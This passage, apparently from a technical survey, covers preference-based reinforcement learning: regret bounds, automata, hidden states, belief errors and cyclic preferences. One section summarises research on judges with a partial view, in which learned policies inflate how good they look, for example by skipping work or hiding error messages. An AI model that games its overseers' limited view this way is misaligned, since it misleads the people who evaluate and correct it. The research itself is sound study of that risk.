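A combination lock with ten digits, each with ten options, shows this difficulty. At each digit, the agent hears a click with probability q if every choice so far is correct, and no click otherwise. There is one visible state, and the judge's internal state is the sequence of digits entered.

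A learner can solve the lock one digit at a time. With q = 1/2, ten tries without a click rule out an option with 99.9% confidence, so 1,000 episodes are enough to find the combination with at least 99% probability. But almost any untried combination could be the right one, so the reward at the last digit has an eluder dimension of at least 10¹⁰, which makes the bound for POR-UCRL useless here.

Kausik and colleagues get a better bound from an existing algorithm, GOLF, which directly estimates the long-run reward of each action after each history. Its estimates at neighbouring steps must be consistent, so the clicks at one digit help it narrow down the choices at the next. Kausik and colleagues define a new dimension that measures how hard it is to correct the estimates at one step once those for all earlier steps are nearly right. For the lock, this dimension is only 10, one for each option.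 They also recommend using a single neural network to estimate these values for all steps, so that the estimates can share structure.

This improvement requires feedback at every digit. Kausik and colleagues prove that if the only click comes at the end, every algorithm's regret is at least of order √(A^H·T), which is 100,000√T here. Comparing whole trajectories does not avoid the problem. Any two wrong combinations have the same score, so the judge's answers are random until the learner happens to enter the right one.

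### Why a fixed opponent is not enough

Always comparing the learner's trajectory with one from the same reference policy turns comparisons into ratings. Wang and colleagues reuse a single recorded trajectory as the reference. This works if only the learner's own policy has to be good. Dueling regret also counts the reference policy's performance, which matters when both trajectories affect someone, such as a user who receives two answers from a chatbot.

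Suppose the reference policy's value is 0.2 below the best. Even if the learner plays an optimal policy from the first round, the shortfall averaged over the two policies is 0.1 per round, which adds up to 1,000 over 10,000 rounds. Regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, however well the learner learns.

Kausik and colleagues prove that an ordinary algorithm always fails when it chooses both policies and treats the difference between their rewards as its reward, unless all policies have the same value. The algorithm maximises the difference, so it learns to pair the best policy with the worst. In the original workshop, it would pair the policy worth 2.25 with "service at every step", which is worth 0, giving an average shortfall of 1.125 per round.

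Their solution takes the confidence sets from an algorithm such as POR-UCRL and changes how the learner uses them.

1. Keep only the policies that are best under at least one plausible model.
2. Play the two whose difference in value is most uncertain.
3. Use the judge's answers to narrow the set of plausible models.

This generalises how LPbRL chooses its policies, and it works for the same reason. A poor opponent remains only while the data are consistent with it being the best policy. For example, suppose two policies always produce the same trajectories and their scores differ by 0.2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better one wins 55% of the time, and about 400 comparisons are typically enough to establish that it is better with 95% confidence. The learner can then drop the opponent, which will have added about 40 to the regret.

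The comparisons depend on differences between rewards, which form a larger class than the rewards themselves. Kausik and colleagues show that taking differences multiplies the eluder dimension by at most 9, apart from a change in the accuracy at which it is measured. With the confidence sets of POR-UCRL, the dueling regret has the same bound as the regret with ratings, up to constants and logarithms. The method needs those confidence sets, so it can't convert an algorithm that only outputs policies.

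### Tracking progress with an automaton

When the designer knows exactly which parts of the history matter, a deterministic finite automaton can record them. It has a finite set of states and moves between them according to fixed rules when certain events occur. The owner's rule needs only two states, "has never worn" and "has worn".

The pair (environment state, automaton state) is Markov, and researchers call the combined environment a product MDP. If the automaton records everything about the past that affects the score, a policy that sees both states needs no other memory. The product has at most |S| × |Q| states, where |S| and |Q| are the numbers of environment and automaton states, so its size does not grow with the length of the episode.

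Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, also use the automaton to replace the human judge. A program scores each trajectory by

w_s × (subtasks completed in the right order) − w_d × (distance to the next subtask),

with w_s much larger than w_d, and prefers the trajectory with the higher score. Suppose w_s = 10 and w_d = 1 in a game where the agent must collect several items in order. A trajectory with two items that ends four squares from the next scores 16, and one with a single item that ends one square from the next scores 9. The program prefers the first.

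The learner doesn't receive these scores. It fits a reward for each action in the product MDP so that the preferred trajectory's discounted total exceeds the other's by at least a margin m, and then trains a policy on that reward. In the static version, all trajectories come from a random policy. The dynamic version repeatedly collects new trajectories from the improved policy and refits the reward. The new trajectories could matter a lot for long tasks, because a random policy may never reach the later subtasks.

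### What the optimality theorem assumes

Alinejad and colleagues prove that the learned policy is within ε of the best for the true score. Their theorem has four assumptions:

- A latent score R* lies behind the preferences, and the preferred trajectory's score is always higher by at least a fixed amount.
- Some reward in the product MDP can put the relevant trajectories in the same order as R*.
- After training, the learned total is within ε_r of R* for most trajectories.
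- Q-learning visits every state-action pair of the product infinitely often.

The last assumption ensures that Q-learning finds the best policy for the learned reward. If the total learned reward is close to R*, that policy is also nearly the best for R*.

The guarantee depends mainly on the third assumption, which fitting preferences does not establish. The order of the trajectories may not determine the best policy, as in the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 3 or 0, 1 and 4. With a margin of 1, both sets of rewards satisfy every comparison, so more comparisons of the same trajectories would not distinguish them. In a deterministic environment, the order alone would be enough because the agent could choose the highest-ranked trajectory.

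"Most trajectories" is also too weak a condition by itself, because the few exceptions might be the ones that the best policy produces, as in the offline examples. The proof adds a term ε_t to ε for these exceptions but does not bound it. The theorem also does not specify how many comparisons or episodes are needed. It is best read as a statement that a good reward model leads to a good policy.

### Experiments with automaton preferences

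Alinejad and colleagues test their method in six simulated environments. Four are grids, from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8, with tasks such as fetching a key, a sword and a shield before fighting a dragon. One of these tasks contains loops, and another allows the agent to collect materials in either order. The fifth is a hilly track where the agent must manage its energy while collecting items. The sixth simulates a warehouse robot whose state consists of 12 numbers, including its position and battery level.

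They compare the static and dynamic versions with a hand-written reward and three methods that turn progress through an automaton directly into rewards. They report that learning from preferences often outperforms these automaton-based methods. Part of the advantage may come from extra information, because the program that generates the preferences can measure the distance to the next subtask, while a typical baseline receives 1 point for progress and loses 0.1 per step. The tests involve no human judges, so they show only that an agent can learn from a consistent program.

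### Which assumptions remain

| Source | How the history affects the reward | What the learner must know | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacchiano and colleagues | Through d trajectory features | The features | Regret of order √T |
| Kausik and colleagues | Through the judge's internal state | A class containing the true reward function | Regret of order √T |
| Alinejad and colleagues | Through the state of an automaton | The automaton and its event labels | Near-optimal in the limit, if the learned reward is accurate |

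All three still assume a latent reward. This reward lets the learner combine comparisons of different pairs into one set of weights or one reward function, and it defines the best policy in the theorems. A judge with changing moods fits the model of Kausik and colleagues only if a single number can represent how much the judge likes each trajectory at the moment of comparison.

They also assume that the agent sees a state with Markov transitions. Suppose a good machine wears out in 50% of its runs if nobody has ever serviced it, and in 80% if somebody has. A learner that pools all these runs might estimate 65%, which is wrong in both cases, and more data would make it more confident without correcting the estimate.

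## What if the state of the environment is hidden?

In a two-step episode, the agent first sees the word "left" or "right", each with probability 1/2. The screen then goes blank, and the agent presses one of two buttons. It earns 1 if the button matches the word and 0 otherwise. A policy that remembers the word always earns 1, but a policy that uses only the current observation has to act the same way after both words, so it earns 1/2 on average.

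A learner that ignores the past has the same problem. Suppose it groups the judge's answers by what was on the screen when the agent pressed the button. The screen was always blank, so all the answers go into one group. Trajectories that end with the left button earn 1 half the time, as do those that end with the right button, so each kind wins half of their comparisons and the buttons look tied, however many answers the learner collects. The answers still contain information about which button is better in each situation. When the word was "left" in both trajectories, a Bradley-Terry judge prefers the left button with probability 0.731. When it was "right" in both, the probability is 0.269. Grouping the answers together averages out this difference. This problem, in which situations that require different actions look identical, is called state aliasing.

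In this small example, the observations still have Markov transitions (a blank screen always follows), so methods for rewards that depend on the history could solve it. Usually a hidden state also affects what the agent sees next, so the observations no longer have the Markov transitions those methods need.

### A best policy still exists

Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022) note in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* that a POMDP with finitely many states, actions, observations and steps always has an optimal policy, though that policy generally depends on the history. If we treat each whole history as a state, the environment is Markov again and backward induction applies.

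The agent can also summarise the history as a belief, a probability for each hidden state given everything it has observed and done. Suppose the workshop operator can't see whether the machine is worn but listens to it before each action. A worn machine rattles 80% of the time and a good one 20%. After the first run, the machine is equally likely to be good or worn. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is good becomes 0.2 if it rattles and 0.8 if it is quiet. Running a quiet machine at step 2 earns an expected 0.8 at that step and 0.4 at the last, a total of 1.2, compared with 1 for servicing it. Running a rattling machine earns an expected total of only 0.3, so the operator should run the machine if it is quiet and service it if it rattles.

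| What the operator knows | Best policy | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the state | Run when good, service when worn | 2.25 |
| Hears the machine | Run, then service if it rattles and run if not, then run | 2.1 |
| Neither | Run, service, run | 2 |

So hiding the state lowers the best achievable value, but an optimal policy still exists. The guarantee for learning, however, can become useless. With 10 observations, 4 actions and 20 steps, there are about 3 × 10³¹ possible histories at the last decision, and about 10³³ complete histories if one more observation follows the last action. With histories as states and an error of 0.1, the theorem for PPS still holds, but the leading term of its bound is about 4 × 10³⁶ comparisons.

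### Why the general case is hard

A better algorithm cannot always avoid this growth. Liu and colleagues describe a POMDP version of the combination lock. The hidden state records whether every action so far has been correct, but the observations are the same either way until the last step, when the agent receives a reward of 1 if it has made no mistakes.

With four actions and 20 steps, there are 4¹⁹, or about 275 billion, possible sequences of the 19 actions that matter. The learner has to try about half of them for an even chance of finding the right one. This result is for a learner that sees the reward. Learning from comparisons instead can't be easier, because a learner that sees the reward could use it and the link function to simulate the judge's answers.

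Computing time is a separate difficulty. Even when the agent knows all the probabilities and rewards, finding an optimal policy in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for such problems. Considering only policies without memory does not help much, since finding the best one is still NP-hard.

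### Observations that reveal enough

The lock is hard because the observations give no information about the state. Liu and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition they call weakly revealing. It uses a matrix for each step, with one column per hidden state that lists the probability of each observation in that state. With S hidden states, the S-th largest singular value of every such matrix must exceed some positive constant. This value is positive exactly when any two mixtures of hidden states with no state in common produce different distributions of observations.

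For the operator who listens to the machine, the columns are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), and the smaller singular value is 0.6. If a worn machine rattled 55% of the time and a good one 45%, the smaller singular value would be 0.1. If both rattled half the time, it would be 0 and the condition would fail.

Their algorithm, Optimistic Maximum Likelihood Estimation (OMLE), explores like POR-UCRL, by playing the policy with the highest value under any model that fits the data well. Here the models include the observation probabilities. Ignoring logarithms, the regret after k episodes is at most √k times a polynomial in the numbers of states, actions, observations and steps, and in the inverse of the constant. The dependence on the constant is unavoidable, because Liu and colleagues prove that as the constant approaches zero, the number of episodes needed must grow in proportion to its inverse,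 until it reaches the exponential number that the lock requires.

A single observation cannot satisfy the condition if there are more hidden states than observations. In that case, Liu and colleagues use sequences of m consecutive observations, and the amount of data needed grows with a power of Aᵐ, where A is the number of actions. They also prove a lower bound of order Aᵐ⁻¹, which *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) describes as the only earlier lower bound for this class. With four actions, Aᵐ⁻¹ is 16 for m = 3 and about 262,000 for m = 10. The version of OMLE for this case explores by taking random actions for the rest of some episodes, so it guarantees a good final policy but may have high regret during learning.

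The left-or-right example is not weakly revealing, because the blank screen is the same in both hidden states and nothing later distinguishes them. It is still easy, because the agent only has to remember one word. It belongs to another class of tractable problems that Liu and colleagues mention, in which the last few observations and actions determine the current state.

All this work assumes that the learner sees the rewards. Wang and colleagues adapt OMLE to learn from judges' preferences between whole trajectories, whether or not a latent reward underlies the preferences. They state that their results for general trajectory comparisons cover POMDPs. For these comparisons, the target is a von Neumann winner, not the policy with the highest value. The computational problem remains, because OMLE has to find optimal policies for many POMDPs to choose a single policy.

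### Learning a reward from beliefs

Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study the narrower problem of recovering the reward from a fixed set of comparisons when the learner has only an imperfect model of the hidden states. They believe theirs is the first guarantee of this kind that holds for a finite number of comparisons.

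Their method has four stages.

1. Learn the transition and observation probabilities from recorded observations and actions.
2. Use Bayes' rule to calculate the belief at each step of every trajectory the judge has compared.
3. Describe each trajectory by its expected features, for example the expected number of times the operator ran a good machine.
4. Fit the reward weights to the judge's answers by maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model.

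An error at any stage carries over to the next. Suppose the learned model gives a worn machine a 70% chance of rattling and a good one 30%, when the correct figures are 80% and 20%. The operator runs the machine three times and hears a rattle before the second and third runs.

| | Correct model | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a good machine at step 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Probability of a good machine at step 3 | 0.027 | 0.070 |
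| Expected runs of a good machine | 1.227 | 1.370 |
| Estimated reward for running a good machine | 1 | 0.90 |

The last row assumes that all other rewards are known to be 0 and that the judge has compared this trajectory with one worth 0 an unlimited number of times. The learner infers a difference of 1.227 from the judge's answers and divides it by 1.370 runs. The result is wrong, and more comparisons would make the learner more certain of it without correcting it.

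The theorem also makes the strong assumption that the judge's answers depend on the expected rewards that the *correct* model gives at the time of each action. This judge in effect knows the true probabilities, sees what the agent sees and never uses hindsight. A real judge might hear the second rattle and conclude that the machine had probably been worn at step 2 as well, which lowers the probability that it was good at that step from 0.2 to 0.135. A judge who could see the machine would also violate the assumption, because averaging Bradley-Terry probabilities over hidden states is different from applying the link to the average reward.

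### When do errors in the belief stay small?

The learner calculates each belief from the previous one, so an error at one step can grow at the next. Zolnouri and Cayci control this growth with two numbers that measure overlap.

To calculate κ_P, take two hidden states and one action. For each possible next state, take the smaller of its two probabilities, and add these up. The sum is 1 if both states lead to the same distribution and 0 if they lead to entirely different next states. κ_P is the smallest sum for any pair of states and any action. κ_Φ is the corresponding number for observations. Both are also minimised over all the models the learner considers possible. The condition is

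α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1.

| Environment | κ_P | κ_Φ | α | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast mixing | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 | Holds |
| Slower mixing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 | Fails |
| Zolnouri and Cayci's four-state example | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.88 | Holds |
| Workshop with rattles | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 | Fails |
| Left or right | 0 | Any | At least 1 | Fails |

When the condition holds, the expected belief error after t steps is at most

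(new error per step) × (1 − αᵗ)/(1 − α),

where the new error per step is proportional to the errors in the model's parameters. With α = 0.5, the second factor never exceeds 2. With α = 1.25, the same recursion would give a factor of 343 after 20 steps, and the bound would be useless unless the model were almost perfect.

High overlap between next states means that the current state soon has little effect on later ones, so old errors in the belief fade. If κ_P is at least 3/4, the condition holds for any observations that overlap at all. But memory has little value in an environment where the effect of past states fades this quickly. In the left-or-right example, memory doubles the reward, but the theorem does not apply because the hidden word never changes, which makes κ_P = 0.

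The condition is also easier to meet when observations reveal little, because a revealing observation changes the belief a lot, so an error in the model has more effect. In a weakly revealing POMDP, however, observations must help distinguish the hidden states, since a learner can't identify those states from observations that are all alike. Both conditions can hold together, as in the four-state example, but only if the transitions mix strongly.

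Zolnouri and Cayci say their condition is sufficient but not necessary, and can be too strict when transitions are slow to mix or nearly deterministic. The left-or-right example supports this, because a learner with a slightly wrong model of the screen would still remember the word.

### Three sources of error in the reward

With N comparisons, d reward weights and trajectories of H steps, the final bound on the error in the weights is of order

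√d/(ρ√N) + HBε/√ζ + R√ζ,

leaving out logarithms and constants that depend on the problem. Here ρ is the smallest slope of the logistic link, ε is a bound on the average belief error, B limits the size of the features at each step, and R limits the size of the weights. The number ζ adds a little artificial information in every direction, so that the calculation works even if the comparisons leave some combinations of weights unmeasured.

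The √d/(ρ√N) term is the usual sampling error, which shrinks as the judge makes more comparisons. The HBε/√ζ term comes from wrong beliefs, and R√ζ is the error added by the artificial information. Zolnouri and Cayci choose ζ roughly in proportion to ε, so both of these terms are of order √ε. To halve them, the learner has to cut the belief error to a quarter, since more comparisons don't reduce them.

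The bound's constants are so large that it is uninformative in the paper's own reward experiment, where H = 10, B = 0.1, R = 1 and the smallest belief error is 0.05. Even with that belief error and unlimited comparisons, the full bound is about 8, while no estimate within the allowed range could be wrong by more than 4.4 in the same units. The belief error would have to be about 0.01 for the bound to be informative.

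Certifying such a small error is harder still, because the formula for ε has a term that remains even if the learned model is exact. With α = 0.5, ten steps, 10,000 comparisons and a failure probability of 0.05, that term alone is 8.6, but a belief error cannot exceed 1. So the theorem is more useful for showing how errors combine than for deciding how much data to collect.

Zolnouri and Cayci learn the model with a version of expectation-maximisation, which alternates between inferring the hidden states from the current model and updating the model to fit those states. They prove that this algorithm converges to a neighbourhood of the true parameters if it starts close enough to them. A separate method has to supply that starting point.

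### Three separate experiments

The experiments are synthetic, and each one tests a single stage.

- **Beliefs.** In environments with 20 hidden states, the researchers disturbed the true model by a known amount and compared the resulting beliefs with the correct ones over 25 steps. The error rose at first and then levelled off. It was larger when α was larger and grew roughly in proportion to the disturbance, as the theorem predicts.
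- **The model.** They ran the expectation-maximisation method on five environments with 25 hidden states, using 80,000 trajectories each time. After 20 rounds, the typical error had fallen to 42% of its starting value, and it then changed little. They had selected environments that met the theorem's conditions, with α close to 0.5, so the test does not show how common such environments are.
- **The reward.** They added belief errors of 0.05 to 0.30 directly to the trajectory features and used between 10 and 50,000 comparisons. More comparisons reduced the error in the weights, and larger belief errors generally increased it.

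No experiment ran all the stages together, and none involved human judges or a policy trained on the learned reward.

### A good reward is not yet a good policy

Zolnouri and Cayci leave policy optimisation to future work, and two problems remain before their result could guarantee a near-best policy. The first is planning, which is PSPACE-complete even with the exact reward. The learner would also have to plan with an imperfect model.

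The bound is also limited by coverage, because it measures errors mainly in the directions that the recorded comparisons cover. Zolnouri and Cayci show that a small error in the weights implies a small error in the value of the policy that generated the data. As in other offline learning, this guarantees little about a policy that visits situations the data rarely include. Their analysis also compares the correct and learned beliefs on the same recorded history, but an agent that acts on wrong beliefs changes the history too.

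### A judge who sees only part of the trajectory

So far, the agent has had a limited view of the state. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) considers the reverse, in which the agent sees the state and the judge does not. For instance, a person rating an AI assistant may see its final message but not the web pages it read or the commands it ran.

In this model, the judge forms a belief about what happened from the visible part of each trajectory, calculates the expected total reward under this belief, and applies the Bradley-Terry model to the expected totals. The learner uses a standard algorithm that assumes the judge saw everything. If each trajectory always produces the same observations, unlimited data lead the learner to a reward that measures how good each trajectory *looks* to the judge. The learner then finds the best policy for that reward.

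In one of their examples, given here with simpler numbers, an agent can either skip a software installation, which is worth 0, or attempt it, which succeeds half the time. Success is worth 4, and failure is worth −2 and always produces an error message. If the agent logs only errors, a success leaves the log empty, just as skipping does. The agent can instead log everything, but the long log annoys the judge and reduces the value of a success to 3. Let p be the judge's probability that an empty log means a success.

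| Choice | True value | Apparent value, p = 0.9 | Apparent value, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the installation | 0 | **3.6** | 0.4 |
| Install, log only errors | **1** | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Install, log everything | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.5** |

With a trusting judge, the learner skips the installation because an empty log looks like a success. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The policy increases how much the judge overestimates it on average, and it looks better than the policy that is actually best. With a suspicious judge, the learner chooses the long log. They call this overjustification. The policy reduces how much the judge underestimates it, but its true value is lower than the best policy's.

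They prove that one of the two must occur whenever the learner's policy looks best but is not, and a truly best policy does not look best. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. This difference is larger for the learner's policy than for the truly best one, because the learner's policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value. Its average overestimation must therefore be higher, or its average underestimation lower. "Deceptive" describes only this result, and the definition does not require intention.

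The learner still converges to a best policy for the reward it inferred, so the learning guarantee has not failed in the ordinary sense. Direct preference optimization has the same problem, according to Lang and colleagues. They also cite 2024 experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Denison and colleagues as evidence of deceptive behaviour in language models trained with judges who had a partial view or limited time.

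### When can the learner correct for a partial view?

The simplest remedy is to show the judge everything that affects the reward. If that is impossible, the learner can try to model the judge's beliefs. Lang and colleagues work out how much this modeling could achieve with unlimited answers and exact knowledge of those beliefs.

We can learn only the average p × (value of a silent success) + (1 − p) × (value of skipping) from an empty log. If p = 0.9 and the judge treats an empty log as worth 3.6, the two values could be 4 and 0 or 3 and 9, and the judge would give the same answers in both cases.

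Additive rewards can resolve this. Suppose the judge also sees an opening message, which has no value in itself, and trusts an empty log 90% after one message and 10% after another. The same two unknown values now appear in two equations:

0.9a + 0.1b = 3.6 and 0.1a + 0.9b = 0.4.

The only solution is a = 4 and b = 0. If the reward could be any function of the whole trajectory, a silent success might have a different value after each message, and two equations would not be enough.

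Under the general theorem, two reward functions likewise produce identical answers exactly when their totals differ by a constant plus a change that averages to zero under the judge's belief for every possible observation. Lang and colleagues call the set of these changes the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the judge's answers determine the total reward of every trajectory up to a constant, and therefore the best policy. The ambiguity contains only zero in their own version of the logging example.

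In another of their examples, the agent can hide error messages, and a successful installation looks the same whether or not errors were hidden. The learner can then infer from the judge's answers only an average of the rewards for the two kinds of success. A reward function that gives an enormous bonus for success with hidden errors fits the data perfectly, so a learner with a correct model of the judge could still learn to hide errors.

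When there is no ambiguity, a small mistake about the judge's beliefs causes only a small error in the reward, but the error is larger when the equations are more similar. In the example above, if the learner assumes 91% and 9% instead of the true 90% and 10%, its estimate of a is wrong by 0.05. If the true figures are 55% and 45% and the learner assumes 56% and 44%, the estimate is wrong by 0.33.

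Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four simulated cases with an artificial judge whose beliefs the learner knew. Ordinary learning failed in all four, while the corrected version found the best policy in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck because some ambiguity remained.

To learn from people, the learner would first have to find out their beliefs, and the comparisons alone may not separate beliefs from values. If skipping is worth 0, a judge who thinks an empty log has a 90% chance of meaning success and values a success at 4 gives the same answers about empty logs as one who thinks the chance is 45% and values a success at 8. People also don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex environment, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only the features that matter for the reward. They also propose letting the judge question the agent about what happened,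 but getting reliable answers is itself an unsolved problem.

Correcting for the judge's view can even produce a worse policy. Lang and colleagues give an example in which some reward functions that fit the judge's answers lead to policies with a lower true value than the policy learned without the correction. They suggest that the learner should act conservatively when several reward functions fit, much as pessimistic methods do with a fixed dataset, but they do not provide an algorithm with a guarantee.

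## What if preferences form cycles?

If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward can explain the answers. This differs from the case of a judge with mistaken beliefs, whose answers still depend on a reward, so a learner can sometimes correct for the mistakes. Researchers who want to learn from a judge with cyclic preferences usually stop assuming a reward and look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

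### Where cycles come from

A single person can have cyclic preferences. Suppose someone picks the cheaper of two similar phones but the better of two very different ones. They could then prefer a basic phone to a mid-range one and the mid-range one to a top model, yet prefer the top model to the basic phone. Wang and colleagues cite experiments that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969 as evidence that people do choose in cycles. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) cites them for the same purpose. Those experiments don't show how often cycles occur when people compare robot movements or chatbot answers.

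Pooling the answers of many people can also create a cycle, even if each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose 40% of raters rank three options in the order A, B, C, 35% in the order B, C, A, and 25% in the order C, A, B. A randomly chosen rater then prefers A to B with probability 0.65, B to C with probability 0.75, and C to A with probability 0.60.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) studies how often majority preferences form cycles by chance. With three raters, three answers and all rankings equally likely, majority votes form a cycle in 12 of 216 cases, or 5.6%. The paper proves that with n answers, the chance of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁exp(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are constants, so it approaches 1 as n grows. A bound of the same form holds if the rankings follow the Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. That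 model has a latent reward, so the cycles appear only because the number of raters is limited. A cycle in a dataset therefore doesn't prove that the underlying probabilities are cyclic.

Recent measurements on language-model data mostly concern machines:

- *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) looks for cycles among answers from two public datasets, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, but with language models as the judges.
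- *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) examines cycles in a language model's own choices and explains them as a mixture of several consistent orderings.
- *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a knowledge test for language models. The "voters" were metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length. The search covered every set of three metrics out of six and every trio of models, so one cycle per subject is a low bar.
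- *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) uses cycles that its authors built themselves, by comparing each pair of UltraFeedback answers on a different criterion.

None of this measures how often human raters produce cycles. There are good theoretical reasons to allow for them, but still little evidence that they matter much in practice.

### A winner that always exists

In a two-player game, each player chooses a policy and tries to have a judge prefer a trajectory from it to one from the other player's policy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither player can improve their chance of winning by changing only their own. A von Neumann winner is a policy that forms an equilibrium when both players use it, which means that no policy beats it with probability above one half.

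With finitely many states, actions and steps, there are finitely many deterministic policies. Let G(i, j) be the probability that policy i beats policy j, minus 1/2. Then G(j, i) = −G(i, j). If the players choose among the policies at random, with probabilities p and q, the first player's average margin is

G(p, q) = Σ pᵢqⱼG(i, j), summed over all pairs i and j.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that

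maxₚ min_q G(p, q) = min_q maxₚ G(p, q).

The left side is the best margin the first player can secure against every opponent. The right side is the lowest margin the second player can hold the first player to. Swapping the players only changes the sign of the margin, so the right side is minus the left side. The two sides are also equal, so both are zero. So some p has a margin of at least zero against every q, which makes it a von Neumann winner. The proof doesn't assume that a reward exists or that preferences are transitive.

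Instead of drawing a new policy before each episode, an agent can get the same effect from a single policy with random actions, but that policy may need to remember earlier actions. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) states that the replacement is always possible with Markov policies, which use only the current state, but this claim is too strong. Suppose an environment has one state and two buttons, and the agent draws a policy that presses left twice in half the episodes and one that presses right twice in the other half. A single Markov policy chooses the two presses independently, so it can't reproduce this behavior. A policy that remembers the first press can, and the theoretical version of the paper's algorithm does use the whole history.

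### A cycle with unequal margins

Suppose A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with probability 0.6, and C beats A with probability 0.7. The margins over 0.5 are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. In a cycle of three options, the winner gives each option a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. The weights for A, B and C are therefore 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, which give probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

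| Opponent | Probability that the mixture wins |
|---|---|
| A | 1/7 × 0.5 + 2/7 × 0.1 + 4/7 × 0.7 = 0.5 |
| B | 1/7 × 0.9 + 2/7 × 0.5 + 4/7 × 0.4 = 0.5 |
| C | 1/7 × 0.3 + 2/7 × 0.6 + 4/7 × 0.5 = 0.5 |

If all three pairs are equally common in the data, a learner that fits a Bradley-Terry reward instead ranks the options by their average chance of winning, which is 0.6 for A, 0.55 for C and 0.35 for B. It then always plays A, the option that the von Neumann winner plays least, and loses to C 70% of the time. Swamy and colleagues prove that reward-based training and direct preference optimization can both miss the von Neumann winner in this way. Their formula for the target of such methods adds up margins, so it gives the Borda winner, although they call it a Copeland winner.

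Pooling raters who each rank A, B and C consistently could not produce these probabilities. Any such ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the three probabilities would add up to at most 2, but here they add up to 2.2. If each rater always answers a given comparison the same way, at least a fifth of the raters must have cyclic preferences.

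### From voting theory to reinforcement learning

The idea comes from voting theory, where Germain Kreweras described it in 1965 and Peter Fishburn studied it further in 1984. Voting theorists call such random choices maximal lotteries. Miroslav Dudík and colleagues brought the idea to machine learning in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015), under the name "von Neumann winner".

Wang and colleagues cite a 2016 theorem by Brandl, Brandt and Seedig that choosing the von Neumann winner is the only rule with two properties. First, merging two groups with the same winner leaves the winner unchanged. Second, roughly, adding copies of an option doesn't affect the other options' shares. Ranking by average win rate lacks the second property. If we add an exact copy of C to the example, A's average falls from 0.6 to 0.5 and C's only from 0.55 to 0.533, so C overtakes A. The von Neumann winner divides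 C's share of 4/7 between C and its copy.

Small changes in the probabilities can still change the winner a lot. If B beat C with probability 0.51 instead of 0.6, the winner would play A, B and C about 2%, 33% and 66% of the time. At 0.49, C beats both others, so the winner always plays C. The winner's performance is much more stable than its mix of choices. If every estimated probability is within 0.02 of the truth, the winner calculated from the estimates wins at least 48% of its comparisons with any rival. According to *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021), Dudík and colleagues made the same distinction.

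### When a reward does exist

Wang and colleagues remark that the von Neumann winner is the reward-maximising policy if preferences come from a latent reward *and* transitions are deterministic. The agent can then choose the trajectory with the highest reward, which no mixture of other trajectories can beat more than half the time.

Swamy and colleagues make the same claim without the condition on transitions, but it fails when the policies' returns are random. One counterexample is the noiseless judge's cycle of dice policies described earlier, in the version where A has value 32 and B and C each have value 5. All three margins are equal, so the von Neumann winner among the three plays each policy a third of the time. Its value is 14, less than half of A's. With a linear link, the two goals agree in every environment.

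### Two copies of the environment

To find a von Neumann winner in an MDP, Wang and colleagues turn the problem into a Markov game, in which two players' actions jointly determine what happens next. Each player acts in a separate copy of the MDP and can't see the other's copy. At the end, the first player receives the probability that the judge prefers its trajectory. In an equilibrium under this restriction on what the players see, both players' policies are von Neumann winners in the original MDP. The restriction is necessary because the agent will eventually act alone and can't respond to a rival's trajectory.

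The duality gap measures the error of the learner's policy. It is the highest probability with which any policy beats the learner's, minus the lowest probability with which the learner's policy beats any opponent. A gap of 0.1 means that no policy beats the learner's with probability above 0.55.

The problem is easier when the judge looks only at the final state, such as how clean a kitchen ends up. Each player then faces an MDP with a reward at the last step. This reward keeps changing because the opponent is learning too, so each player runs an algorithm for adversarial MDPs, which allow the reward to change arbitrarily between episodes. After each episode, one player receives the judge's bit y as its reward and the other receives 1 − y. If the algorithm's regret over K episodes is at most βK^(1−c), then (4β/ε)^(1/c) episodes are enough for a gap of ε.

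For a small MDP, this takes on the order of S²AH³/ε² episodes, with one comparison in each. With 20 states, four actions, ten steps and a gap ε of 0.1, the leading term is 160 million. For linear MDPs with d features, the order is d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷, which is 10²⁸ when d is 10 and the number of steps and the gap stay the same. Both versions are computationally efficient, but the second needs far too much data to be useful.

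If preferences can depend on whole trajectories, Wang and colleagues use their adaptation of OMLE, which also covers hidden states. Under its usual conditions, the number of episodes is of order

(d_P·N_exp·log|P| + d_M·log|M|)/ε².

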